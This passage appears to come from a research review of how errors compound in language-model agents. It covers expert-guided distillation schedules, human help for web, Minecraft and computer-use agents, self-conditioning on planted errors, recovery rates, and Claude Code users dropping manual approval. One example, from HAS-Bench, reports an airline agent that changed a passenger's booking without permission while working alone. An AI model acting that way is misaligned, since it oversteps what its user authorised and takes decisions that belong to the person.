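The expert also had far more to correct in learner histories, because 83% to 85% of them contained an earlier mistake that nobody had fixed, compared with 14% to 19% of the expert's own histories. To test recovery, Gao and colleagues restarted trained learners from histories in which an untrained model had already gone wrong. Learners trained on their own histories with expert-written actions were the most likely to correct the mistake and to finish the task. Lauffer and colleagues had no comparable evidence for their coding agents.

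### Whether the expert's share should decline

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, tested the schedule itself. Their method, Guided-OPD, lowers β from 1 to 0 over the first 80% of training and leaves the learner alone for the rest. The learner trains on reverse KL in its own turns and forward KL in the expert's. The tasks were household chores, science experiments and online shopping, all in text. These are the results for a learner with 1.7 billion parameters and an expert with 30 billion:

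| Expert's share of turns, β | Tasks completed | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 16.1% | 32.3 |
| 0.25 throughout | 16.1% | 34.4 |
| 0.5 throughout | 15.6% | 35.2 |
| 0.75 throughout | 14.8% | 35.9 |
| Exponential decline | 15.8% | 34.4 |
| Linear decline | 17.0% | 36.1 |
| Cosine decline | 19.9% | 37.9 |

A constant share of expert turns improved the partial-credit score but not the number of completed tasks. The researchers suggest that the learner picked up the expert's intermediate steps without enough practice working alone. The best results came from a cosine decline, which lowers β slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. An exponential decline removes most of the expert's help early, while the learner is still weak.

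The cosine and linear curves give the expert the same average share of turns during the decline, so the three-point gap between them comes from timing alone. This effect is surprisingly large, and repeated runs would be needed to confirm it. The comparison of constant and declining shares is still the best evidence here that withdrawal during training matters. Nobody has tested whether letting β fall below 0.6 would help the coding agents too.

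Gao and colleagues found a smaller effect on the final result. They kept the total amount of each kind of data fixed and changed only when the learner saw it. Using most of the expert's complete attempts early put the learner 9 to 13 points ahead halfway through training, but at most two points ahead at the end. Saving most of the distillation data for later raised the final success rate by two to three points.

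In *From Dissonance to Orchestration (2026)*, every level of expert intervention made training more stable, meaning the learner kept more of its best performance afterwards. But with interventions at 31.5%, that best performance was lower than with no interventions.

In all these schemes, the expert supplies labels or scores until training ends. Tan and colleagues also reduced the weight of this feedback. Their learner acts alone throughout, and training shifts gradually from distillation to reinforcement learning while keeping a small weight on the expert's feedback. With a 1.7-billion-parameter learner, this method averaged 71.6% across three kinds of task, compared with 64.9% for distillation alone and 68.9% for the expert. On household tasks, switching abruptly to reinforcement learning halfway through training gave a worse final result than the gradual change. This resembles the finding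 on gradual filter removal, but Tan and colleagues' method also gave more weight to turns where the learner was uncertain or disagreed with the expert, which may explain part of the gap.

### Letting the learner's mistakes set the schedule

A fixed schedule does not depend on whether the learner needs help at a particular turn. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *UOPD*, measured how much this matters by having an expert correct a single one of the learner's actions in household tasks, without any training. The learner succeeded about 14% of the time alone, 16% when the expert replaced one randomly chosen action, and 26% when the expert replaced an action to which it had given a low probability.

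Changing one decision while keeping the model the same is close to a clean test for compounding error. After a well-chosen correction, the expert also gave higher probabilities to the learner's later actions, and fewer attempts returned to places the learner had already visited. Some of the gain may come from the expert completing a hard step that the learner could not have done even if it had made no earlier mistakes.

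Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, let the size of the disagreement set the chance of a takeover. The learner proposes a complete turn. For each token, r is the expert's probability divided by the learner's, and the method averages r − 1 − log r over the turn. If the average is s, the expert takes over with probability

s / (1 + s).

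An average of 0.25 gives a 20% chance of a takeover, and an average of 3 gives 75%. Takeovers become rarer as the learner comes to resemble the expert, without a preset schedule.

The researchers compared this with Guided-OPD, using a smaller expert than in the original Guided-OPD work. On simulated science experiments, their 1.7-billion-parameter learner completed 27.5% of tasks. Guided-OPD completed 16.2%, slightly less than the 17.1% of plain distillation, so a preset decline in the expert's involvement doesn't always help. Guided-OPD did beat plain distillation on every type of household task. Better timing explains only part of the new method's lead, because the method also adjusts the training formula for text that the expert wrote. Without this adjustment, the result fell to 21.5%.

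### A coding agent that finishes training without its expert

In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) withdrew the expert completely before the end of training. Their agent writes test programs for computer chip designs. A simulator runs each program and measures its coverage, or how much of the design it exercises. The agent then revises the program up to three times, seeing only its latest draft and the simulator's response. An old mistake can therefore affect later turns only if it is still in the draft.

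The learner has 4 billion parameters, and the expert is the same model that Li and colleagues used. Training had three stages. The learner first copied the expert's drafts and revisions. It then wrote its own drafts, and the expert revised the worst ones. In the last stage, the learner revised its own worst drafts. Throughout, the learner trained on the revisions that most improved coverage in the simulator. The researchers tested the agent on 83 chip designs, each with a required level of coverage.

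| Training completed | First drafts that passed | Passed after three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 28.4% |
| Copying the expert | 45.5% | 60.2% |
| Expert revises the learner's drafts | 48.7% | 67.0% |
| Learner revises its own drafts | 48.2% | 69.2% |
| The expert itself, for comparison | 29.6% | 63.9% |

When the expert began revising the learner's drafts, the pass rate rose by 3 points for first drafts and 7 points for revised ones. In the final stage, only the revised drafts improved, and only slightly. Training on the learner's own drafts therefore seems to have taught it mainly to repair them. The learner also overtook its expert, which was possible because the simulator still evaluated its work.

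Training on the mixed data from all the stages at once gave worse results than training on the stages in order. The researchers think the early examples diluted the later ones, which matched the mistakes the learner was still making.

### Corrections the learner cannot follow

An expert can give the right correction and still make the learner worse. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2025) studied experts that have information the learner can't see. Their method, LEAP, follows DAgger with β set to zero, so the learner attempts each task alone. The expert, GPT-4o, then rewrites the reasoning and actions in failed attempts. In a household simulation, the expert received a list of object locations.

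The learner, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, completed 65.7% of unfamiliar household tasks after copying demonstrations. One round of corrections raised this to 91.0%. GPT-4o completed only 65.7% of the tasks when it did them without the list.

The result depended on how the expert used the list. Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five sets of instructions, ranging from ignoring the list to using it freely, and trained a separate learner with each. The learner's success rate was 73.1% when the expert ignored the list, 91.0% when the expert used it moderately, and 5.2% when the expert used it freely, which was far worse than before any corrections.

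In one task, the learner had to find two kettles. The expert that used the list freely told it to go straight to a particular stove burner because a kettle was there. The learner couldn't have known this, so the correction taught it to act on knowledge it didn't have. The moderate expert told it to check the places where kettles usually are, which it can do in any kitchen.

A bound in the paper expresses the trade-off. If J is now the expected total reward over T steps, then after N rounds at least one learner π satisfies

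J(π)/T ≥ J(π*)/T − H(ε + γ).

Here ε is the gap between the expert's choices and the best choices possible with only the information the learner sees. H measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake, and γ accounts for imperfect training and shrinks with more rounds. Giving the expert more information raises J(π*), but it can raise ε by more.

LEAP helped less in a coding task, where the agent carried out instructions by typing shell commands and the expert could see the correct command. A 70-billion-parameter learner improved from 60.3% to 71.8%, about level with GPT-4o's 71.3%. An 8-billion-parameter learner improved from 41.4% to 49.9%.

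None of the studies of phased withdrawal described here used human experts, who could make this problem worse. A developer reviewing an agent's work often knows things about the project that aren't in its files. If she replaces a command without giving a reason, an agent trained on her correction may learn to guess. In LEAP's terms, a more useful correction would show the agent where it could have found the answer.

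## Computer-use and game agents that receive human help

In all the coding experiments described so far, the expert was another language model. Humans are the experts in several studies of agents that play games or use a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing.

In some studies, a person fixes a step or gives advice while the agent works, and the model stays the same, so removing the help shows how much the person was contributing. In others, developers train the model on people's corrections and then test it alone, which shows how much the model learned. Neither result predicts the other. For example, a web agent whose success rate halves when its human partner leaves might do much better alone after being trained on that partner's corrections.

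### A web agent with and without a partner

In *CowPilot*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the same web agent with and without a human partner. Their software is a browser extension in which a language model carries out tasks on websites. Before each action, the extension highlights the button or field the model has chosen and shows the model's reasoning. The action goes ahead within five seconds unless the person objects. The person can also pause the agent, take a few steps and hand back control. The extension adds those steps to the agent's history so that the agent can carry on from the new page.

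Three of the researchers acted as partners on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses self-hosted websites.

| Who did the tasks | Success | Steps by the person | Steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 0 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| A person alone | 89% | 9.9 | 9.9 |

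GPT-4o's human partner took only 15% of the steps, but GPT-4o succeeded about half as often without that help. Llama's partner took 47% of the steps, and Llama almost always failed when it worked alone.

With a human partner, GPT-4o took the last step itself in 52% of tasks, barely more than the 48% it completed alone. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from tasks the person finished. People seem to have done what the agent couldn't do, rather than made small corrections that let it succeed by itself, though some may have taken the last step only because they were already in control.

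The partners also knew the system well, and they could overrule the agent's judgment of whether it had succeeded. If each partner tried every task, the lead over people working alone is about five attempts out of 81.

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, gave the same software to 20 recruited users. Each user did ten set tasks and ten they chose themselves. On average, users took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a set task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task they chose. Some never stepped in, so withdrawing human help would have changed nothing for them, while others stepped in late and then tended to keep control.

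Users intervened when the agent made a mistake, got stuck in a loop, or couldn't operate a control on a page. They also intervened when they realised they had left something out of their instructions, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted. Without the user's help, an agent doesn't get these missing details, even if it never makes a mistake.

In an airline customer service example from *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to move a passenger to the cheapest flight on the following day. Working alone, it changed the booking without permission and kept it in business class. When it could ask, it learned that the passenger wanted economy. Across six kinds of task, making the human an equal partner led to success on up to 65.4% of the tasks that an agent had failed alone. Giving the human more authority than that brought smaller gains and sometimes made the results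 worse. The benchmark sets each participant's persona, which suggests that the humans were simulated.

In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a language model played the user. The agent answered 30.3% of 162 questions correctly by itself, and 51.9% when the simulated user had a human-written plan for each question. *Magentic-UI* calls this a lower bound on the value of human help, because a real user could step in at any time. However, in 18% of tasks the agent gave no final answer and the simulated user supplied one. The plans often contained the correct answer, so those tasks may account for much of the gain.

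### How many failures to allow before asking

Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, varied how long an agent struggled before it asked a person for help. They used Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. A language model breaks a goal, such as making a stone pickaxe, into smaller jobs, and another program carries them out using only the image on the screen. A job fails if it takes more than a set number of steps. The agent then tries again, and it asks a human expert for help when

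n_fail > n_max,

where n_fail is the number of failures in a row and n_max is a threshold that the designer chooses. With a threshold of 3, the agent asks after its fourth failure. With an infinite threshold, it never asks.

The expert gives advice but doesn't take the controls. For example, an agent may try to mine stone with its bare hands or wander over the surface, when mining stone requires a pickaxe and the easiest way to find it is to dig down. A separate language model generates written questions for the expert and turns the answers into a plan. Ten experienced players each helped with 15 tasks, at a threshold of 3.

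| Tasks | Success alone | Success with help | Human's share of the total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3 stages) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium (4–5 stages) | 64% | 96% | 7.5% |
| Hard (6–9 stages) | 10% | 82% | 6.3% |

How the system collected advice also mattered. When experts read the agent's log and wrote advice directly, they spent an average of 310 seconds per task instead of 79, and success on hard tasks was 68%.

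Much of the gap on hard tasks probably comes from missing knowledge. An agent that doesn't know how to get stone would fail even from a clean start. The advice is also added only to the agent's instructions for the current task, so the agent would lack the same knowledge on a later attempt.

Changing the threshold gives better evidence about compounding error, because the same kind of advice is available at every setting and only the delay differs. On the stone pickaxe, a hard task, raising the threshold from 1 to 3 cut the human's share of the time from nearly 30% to 10%. The success rate fell sharply at thresholds above 3. On the wooden sword, a medium task, the success rate stayed at 100% up to a threshold of 5.

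Wang and colleagues conclude that too much autonomy lets an agent get into states it can't escape by itself. For example, an agent that looks for wood in a desert keeps searching until its time runs out. Making the pickaxe takes more stages than making the sword, and each stage depends on the ones before it, so the agent can get stuck in more places. The time needed to make the pickaxe also became less predictable as the threshold rose. The researchers suggest that some attempts succeeded by luck while others went round in long loops.

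The results don't show why later help failed. Even with a threshold of 6, the agent should eventually ask for help, so the failed attempts must have either ended before it asked or reached a point where advice no longer worked. It would be a much weaker finding that the agent ran out of time than that it reached a state from which even an expert couldn't rescue it.

The human's share of the time also exaggerates the saving, because each extra failure lengthens the attempt and lowers the share even if the human does just as much work. The human's actual time on the pickaxe did fall, but it levelled off at about 50 to 60 seconds. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that complex tasks will always need some human involvement. The levelling off may only reflect gaps in this agent's knowledge, since a model that already knew how to get stone might need no help.

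Counting failures also delays help until several have occurred. The computer-use agent in *OS-Kairos* (2025) instead rates its confidence at each step and asks for help when the rating is low.

### Correcting a computer-use agent during its attempts

None of these agents learned anything lasting from the people who helped them. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a computer-use model that did train on human corrections, which people made while it worked:

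1. An annotator receives a task on a virtual computer.
2. The latest version of the model proposes possible next actions and gives its reasoning.
3. The annotator accepts one of them or writes a better thought and action.
4. The computer carries out the chosen action, and the annotator sees the result before the next decision.
5. Attempts that pass a quality check join the data that the model learns to copy. Weaker ones go into an earlier, broader stage of training.
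6. The developers regularly update the model and the tasks, so that annotators work on its current weaknesses.

Previously, annotators had corrected recordings of finished attempts. The developers considered this inefficient because it revealed a weakness only after the task had failed. If the agent opened the wrong menu at step 5, an annotator could mark the right one but couldn't see what would have happened next. In another part of the project, people couldn't reliably reconstruct the reasoning behind actions recorded earlier, so the developers had them speak their thoughts aloud while they worked.

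The live data is only partly on-policy, although the developers call it "strictly on-policy". When an annotator overrides a bad click, the agent never reaches the states that click would have led to, so the data probably contains few examples of recovering from several mistakes in a row.

ByteDance reports no experiment that isolates the benefit of live correction. The closest comparison is between the model trained on the annotated data, which scored 43.0% on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks, and the same model after further reinforcement learning, which scored 47.5%. But that gain came from reinforcement learning. The previous version of the model scored 42.5%, but it differed in many other ways. A direct test would train separate copies of the model on complete demonstrations, corrected recordings and live corrections, each produced with the same amount of annotator time.

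### Written guidance in place of a person

Live correction requires a person at every step. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) replaces that person with written notes (a GUI, or graphical user interface, is the windows and menus on a screen). The researchers first studied where their agents failed. Failures clustered in the early steps, and four types kept recurring:

- The agent declared the task finished too soon.
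- It repeated an action that wasn't working.
- It looked for menus or settings that didn't exist.
- It understood the instruction but chose the wrong function or dialog box.

For each task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares successful and failed attempts and writes notes on how to proceed, what to look for, what to avoid and how to tell when the task is complete. In one task, the agent must replace every question mark in a document with an exclamation mark. The notes include a warning not to tick "Regular expressions", because the program would then treat the question mark as a special symbol.

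The agent starts a task without the notes. After 1 to 20 steps, the same model receives them and tries to finish. The researchers train the model only on successful attempts and, as in Lauffer and colleagues' method, only on the steps after it received the notes. The model does not see the notes during training or later use. Because the improved agent fails in new places, the researchers repeat the process.

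These are the results on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| STEP3-VL-10B | 24.1% | 53.2% |

The training data also included the learner's own successes and complete attempts by stronger models, so the continuations explain only part of these gains. The notes clearly contributed, since after the first round the 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.7% when the process included notes and 39.9% when it didn't.

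Another of the paper's experiments tests for compounding error more directly. The researchers took 142 tasks that Qwen3-VL-8B had failed, let it take between 1 and 20 steps, and had another model finish without notes. Some of the success rates were:

| Model that took over | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3% | 64.1% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62.0% | 59.9% | 47.9% |
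| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, trained with notes | 59.2% | 51.4% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained with notes | 42.3% | 42.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 12.7% | 16.9% | 26.1% |

Claude's success rate fell by 33 points on the same set of tasks. This is strong evidence that the weaker agent's steps made the tasks harder to complete, and the researchers attribute the drop to mistakes that even a strong model can't fully undo. The drop also suggests that a supervisor who checks on a weak agent after 20 steps will turn fewer failing attempts into successes than one who checks after two.

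The last row appears to show a model taking over from itself, which should give about the same success rate whenever the handover happens, yet the rate doubled. The researchers think the opening steps give weak models some direction, but this doesn't explain why a model would benefit from steps it would have taken anyway. Perhaps the handover gives it a second chance after it has stopped too early or got stuck. If late handovers have that advantage, Claude's results may understate the harm done by the earlier steps.

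All the trained learners here are well behind the best computer-use agents. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), leading agents exceeded 85% on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026, compared with 72% for people on the original benchmark. But the best agent completed only 20.6% of the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which typically take a person about 1.6 hours and an agent more than 300 tool calls. Common failures included losing track of the user's constraints, missing information that appeared partway through, and not checking the work.

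## Long tasks that a language model carries out without correction

When Claude took over from a weaker computer-use agent, it succeeded less often the longer the weaker agent had worked. The weaker agent's steps may have damaged the documents, so this doesn't show whether an agent also becomes more error-prone as its own mistakes accumulate. Testing that requires a task whose steps stay equally hard throughout and each have a known right answer.

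### Keeping a running sum

Sinha and colleagues built such a task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total that starts at 0, and reports the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (37) and "chair" (−12), the correct totals are 37 and 25.

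Long tasks usually require both planning (deciding what to do) and execution (doing it). Here the model is given the plan as words and the knowledge as a dictionary, so it only has to execute. In the main experiments, the models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

All but the two smallest of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

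Even under a constant risk, if a model gets each step right with probability p and one mistake ruins the attempt, its success rate falls to s after about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. A model that is right 99% of the time reaches a 50% success rate after about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time after about 693.

But the accuracy of individual turns also fell. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. One mistake therefore didn't lower the later scores, so the decline means the models made new mistakes more often as they went on.

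### Planting errors in the history

The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with a history in which they set the share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was the same length at every error rate.

The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with a flawless history, so part of the decline came from length. Every increase in the share of planted errors reduced accuracy further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a flawless history, so greater size largely solved the problem of length. They were still subject to self-conditioning, since their accuracy also fell as the share of planted errors increased.

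The researchers suggest that this follows from how language models learn. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text may continue the pattern in a column of wrong sums, just as it follows correct examples in a prompt.

This comes close to the clean test for compounding error, because the model, the task and the length stay the same and only the earlier mistakes differ. It's harder to say how much self-conditioning matters in real work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). Nobody varied the history in those attempts, so some agents may have repeated a mistake because they couldn't find an alternative.

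### What reduces self-conditioning

Qwen3 models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect in this task. At turn 100, they were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. One reason may be that their training rewards correct answers instead of likely text. Another may be that the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the researchers observed that the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

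The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 also kept going for longer when the researchers showed it only its most recent turns, and smaller windows worked better. Dropping earlier turns is easy in a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs from them. A coding agent that could no longer see its early turns might lose track of what the user had asked for.

Prompting the models at each turn to verify their last total and recalculate it if necessary gave mixed results. Gemma models improved at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

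### Correcting the record as well as the action

A bad edit stays in the agent's history even after a supervisor undoes it, so self-conditioning could keep the agent more likely to err.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested whether it helps to point the mistake out. They gave reasoning models a problem together with a wrong solution, usually another model's, and told them to check it before solving the problem themselves. They also tried cleaning the record. In that version, the model first wrote a general strategy without seeing the wrong solution, then used the strategy to keep only the useful steps from it. These are the results on 132 hard science questions:

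| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Wrong solution, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 35.7% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 16.9% | 43.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 58.4% |

Filtering recovered most of the loss on this test, but less on some others. Explicitly telling the models that the solution was wrong did not prevent the harm. In a number puzzle, their new answers were still structured like the wrong one. The strongest models were affected much less. Across four sets of competition mathematics problems, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's score by at most about 6 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most about 4.

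These were thinking models, so thinking doesn't always protect against errors in the context. The results probably differ from those on the running sum because the old text matters more to the new answer. The Qwen3 models could ignore nearly all their past totals, but a failed solution to the same problem is hard to ignore, especially when the model is told to check it. A coding agent on its third attempt at a bug has the same difficulty with its earlier failed fixes.

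*Pigeonholing* (2026) planted randomly chosen wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Models repeated these answers, and did so more often as the number of planted answers grew. This is evidence that a wrong solution can do harm even if the model was unlikely to make the same error on its own.

Training can help too. Cheng and colleagues taught GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a solution wrong. On one set of mathematics problems, its accuracy after seeing a wrong solution rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had reached without seeing any solution. It also became worse at using correct solutions.

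### A counter that slips only when something disturbs it

A running sum combines several skills, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which skill failed. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored three skills separately over 400 steps, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with thinking turned off. Each message contained a code and two numbers. The model had to number the record, copy the code and add the two numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before.

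In 20 runs on each of two machines, the counter never went wrong. Errors in copying and adding stayed roughly level, although the data don't rule out a doubling. Errors in spotting duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Much of that rise came from the task, because duplicates of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier can only occur late. The model also began to report new codes as duplicates once it had seen many. The rise remained when Serval looked only at steps with no earlier error of any kind, though this left just five late errors per machine. Self-conditioning therefore doesn't seem to be the whole cause.

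The counter was still fragile. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, the counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines. In another test, he changed one past answer so that the counter was 10 too high. The model carried the wrong count forward in all 20 runs. When a program inserted the true count before every later message, the counter returned to the correct value within two steps in all 20 runs.

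This confirms that the model relies on its own record, but it isn't self-conditioning, because one mistake persisted without making new ones more likely. A model that goes from 110 to 111 when the true count is 101 has added 1 correctly, and Sinha and colleagues would score that turn as right. Serval's results also qualify the claim that performance generally declines with length, since a simple enough skill held up for 400 steps when nothing disturbed it.

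A single correction was unreliable while the irrelevant text continued. In 15 runs, the program stated the true count only once, just after the first error. The model never returned to the true count in five of these runs and kept it to the end in four. In the other six, it lost the count again or the run ended too soon to judge. With a reminder before every message, none of 20 runs had a counter error, compared with 15 without reminders and 19 with neutral text of the same length. The program always had the true count, which a human supervisor may not.

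### Telling a rising risk from a constant one

When the risk of error is the same at every step, the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. The average risk rises during a task if mistakes make further mistakes more likely, because a growing share of attempts contain one. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its record contains an error, and on 5% afterwards. After 100 steps, 63% of attempts contain an error, so the average risk at the next step is 3.5%.

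Many benchmarks can't detect this compounding because any mistake fails the task, and compounding begins only after the first mistake. In the example, 37% of attempts are flawless after 100 steps, exactly as they would be if the risk had stayed at 1%. Compounding affects the success rate only when an agent can make a mistake and still finish the task.

A success rate that falls faster than exponentially is therefore weak evidence of compounding. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant risk of failure, it would have completed 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22.2%. The paper attributes such gaps to agents persisting in their errors. But the average over its ten models fell less than a constant risk would imply, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to about 34%, and was slightly higher, 52.1%, on the longest tasks. Differences in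 difficulty between the sets of tasks could produce both patterns.

### Half-lives and METR's task data

The best-known evidence for a constant risk of failure comes from METR, a research organisation that tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured how long people took to do them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success.

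Claude 3.7 Sonnet's half-life, the task length at which it succeeded half the time, was 59 minutes. If the risk of failure is constant, it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes and 99% of the time only on tasks of under a minute. METR's estimate for 80% success was 15 minutes, within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as a hint that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant risk would imply. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

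In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant risk after a new analysis of METR's data. It used a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)ᵏ),

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t and c sets the scale. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. They also made very high reliability hard to predict, because another curve that fits the data equally well gives a task length for 99% success 20 times as long.

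A falling risk would be surprising if errors compound, but Zhao proved that such a curve can't rule out a risk that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks give evidence about the risk within each task. If it is constant, four runs of a task are as likely to all succeed as one run of a task four times as long, so the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the length for one run. In an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3. In the Weibull model this gives a k of about 1.6, which means the risk rises during a task.

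That conclusion depends on the opening steps of a long task being no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this, with thinking enabled, on a chain of sums in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. With gpt-oss-20b, extending the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered accuracy on the first 48 by about 32 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. METR's long tasks may likewise be harder from the start, in which case little can be inferred from the 1.6 about what happens during a task.

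Using checkpoints within one run avoids this assumption. In Zhao's 48-step task, the share of runs still correct at the end was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the risk of a first error had stayed constant within each task. So that risk rose during the run. Because no wrong answer comes before a first error, the rise can't be due to errors compounding, and a supervisor who corrected every wrong answer would not have prevented it.

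### How often current agents recover

Whether a mistake ruins a long task depends largely on how likely the agent is to repair it. In a simple model from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that has made an error has, at each step, probability r of repairing it and probability b of failing because of it, so the error eventually causes failure with probability b/(b + r). If b is 5%, raising r from 5% to 45% reduces the probability of eventual failure from 50% to 10%.

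Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in recorded attempts at computer tasks. Agents recovered unaided from 55% of errors in desktop tasks, usually within two steps, and from 33% in web tasks. The desktop rate was 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, but only 18% when they repaired some and 21% when they repaired none.

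Agents recover from far more of their errors when feedback is clear. In *LH-Bench* (2026), three coding agents that turned designs into web pages recovered from 70% of their errors overall. The rate was above 85% when a tool reported the fault precisely, as a compiler does, and 17% when the signal was ambiguous. Weaker models recover less often. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 recovered from about 19% of its faulty steps.

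These averages include many slips that are easy to see and fix. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers only mistakes that had ruined an attempt at a long desktop task. Human reviewers located each mistake. The researchers restored the computer to that point or a later one and let the same agent continue, with its last 20 screenshots available to it.

| Steps since the mistake | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
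|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 29% | 17% |
| 10 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 20 | 0% | 18% | 6% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strongest agents rarely fail, so the later rows are based on few cases, but three weaker models also failed to recover from any mistake at 25 steps. Most of the mistakes were misreadings, bad plans or stopping too early, none of which produces an error message.

The three agents in the table recovered from 18% of these states unaided, 24% when told that an earlier mistake existed, and 37% when told where it was and what kind it was. A supervisor who can say where and what the mistake is therefore helps much more than one who only reports that something has gone wrong.

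Training on recoveries raised the recovery rate of a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 0.4% to 10.3%. Training on successful attempts alone left the rate unchanged. Even the improved model never recovered once 20 steps had passed. A short window protected the running sum from old errors, but here it removes the evidence an agent needs to find them.

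## Claude Code: human approval replaced by an automatic check

Outside the laboratory, people have been withdrawing their corrections from Claude Code in two stages. First, individual users chose to stop approving the agent's actions. Then, in August 2026, Anthropic began making an automatic check the default. Most of the data on both stages come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and benefits if customers trust it to work alone.

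### Users who stopped approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Auto mode didn't exist yet, so no second model reviewed the actions in the user's place.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next, often many actions.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users supervising much like the driver in HG-DAgger, stepping in only when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent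 was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, and the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

These figures can't show what withdrawal causes, because users chose when to stop approving. They may have stopped when the agent was already doing well, or when the work could do little harm. The most experienced users were also unusually active. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day or more. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate by giving users more time to object.

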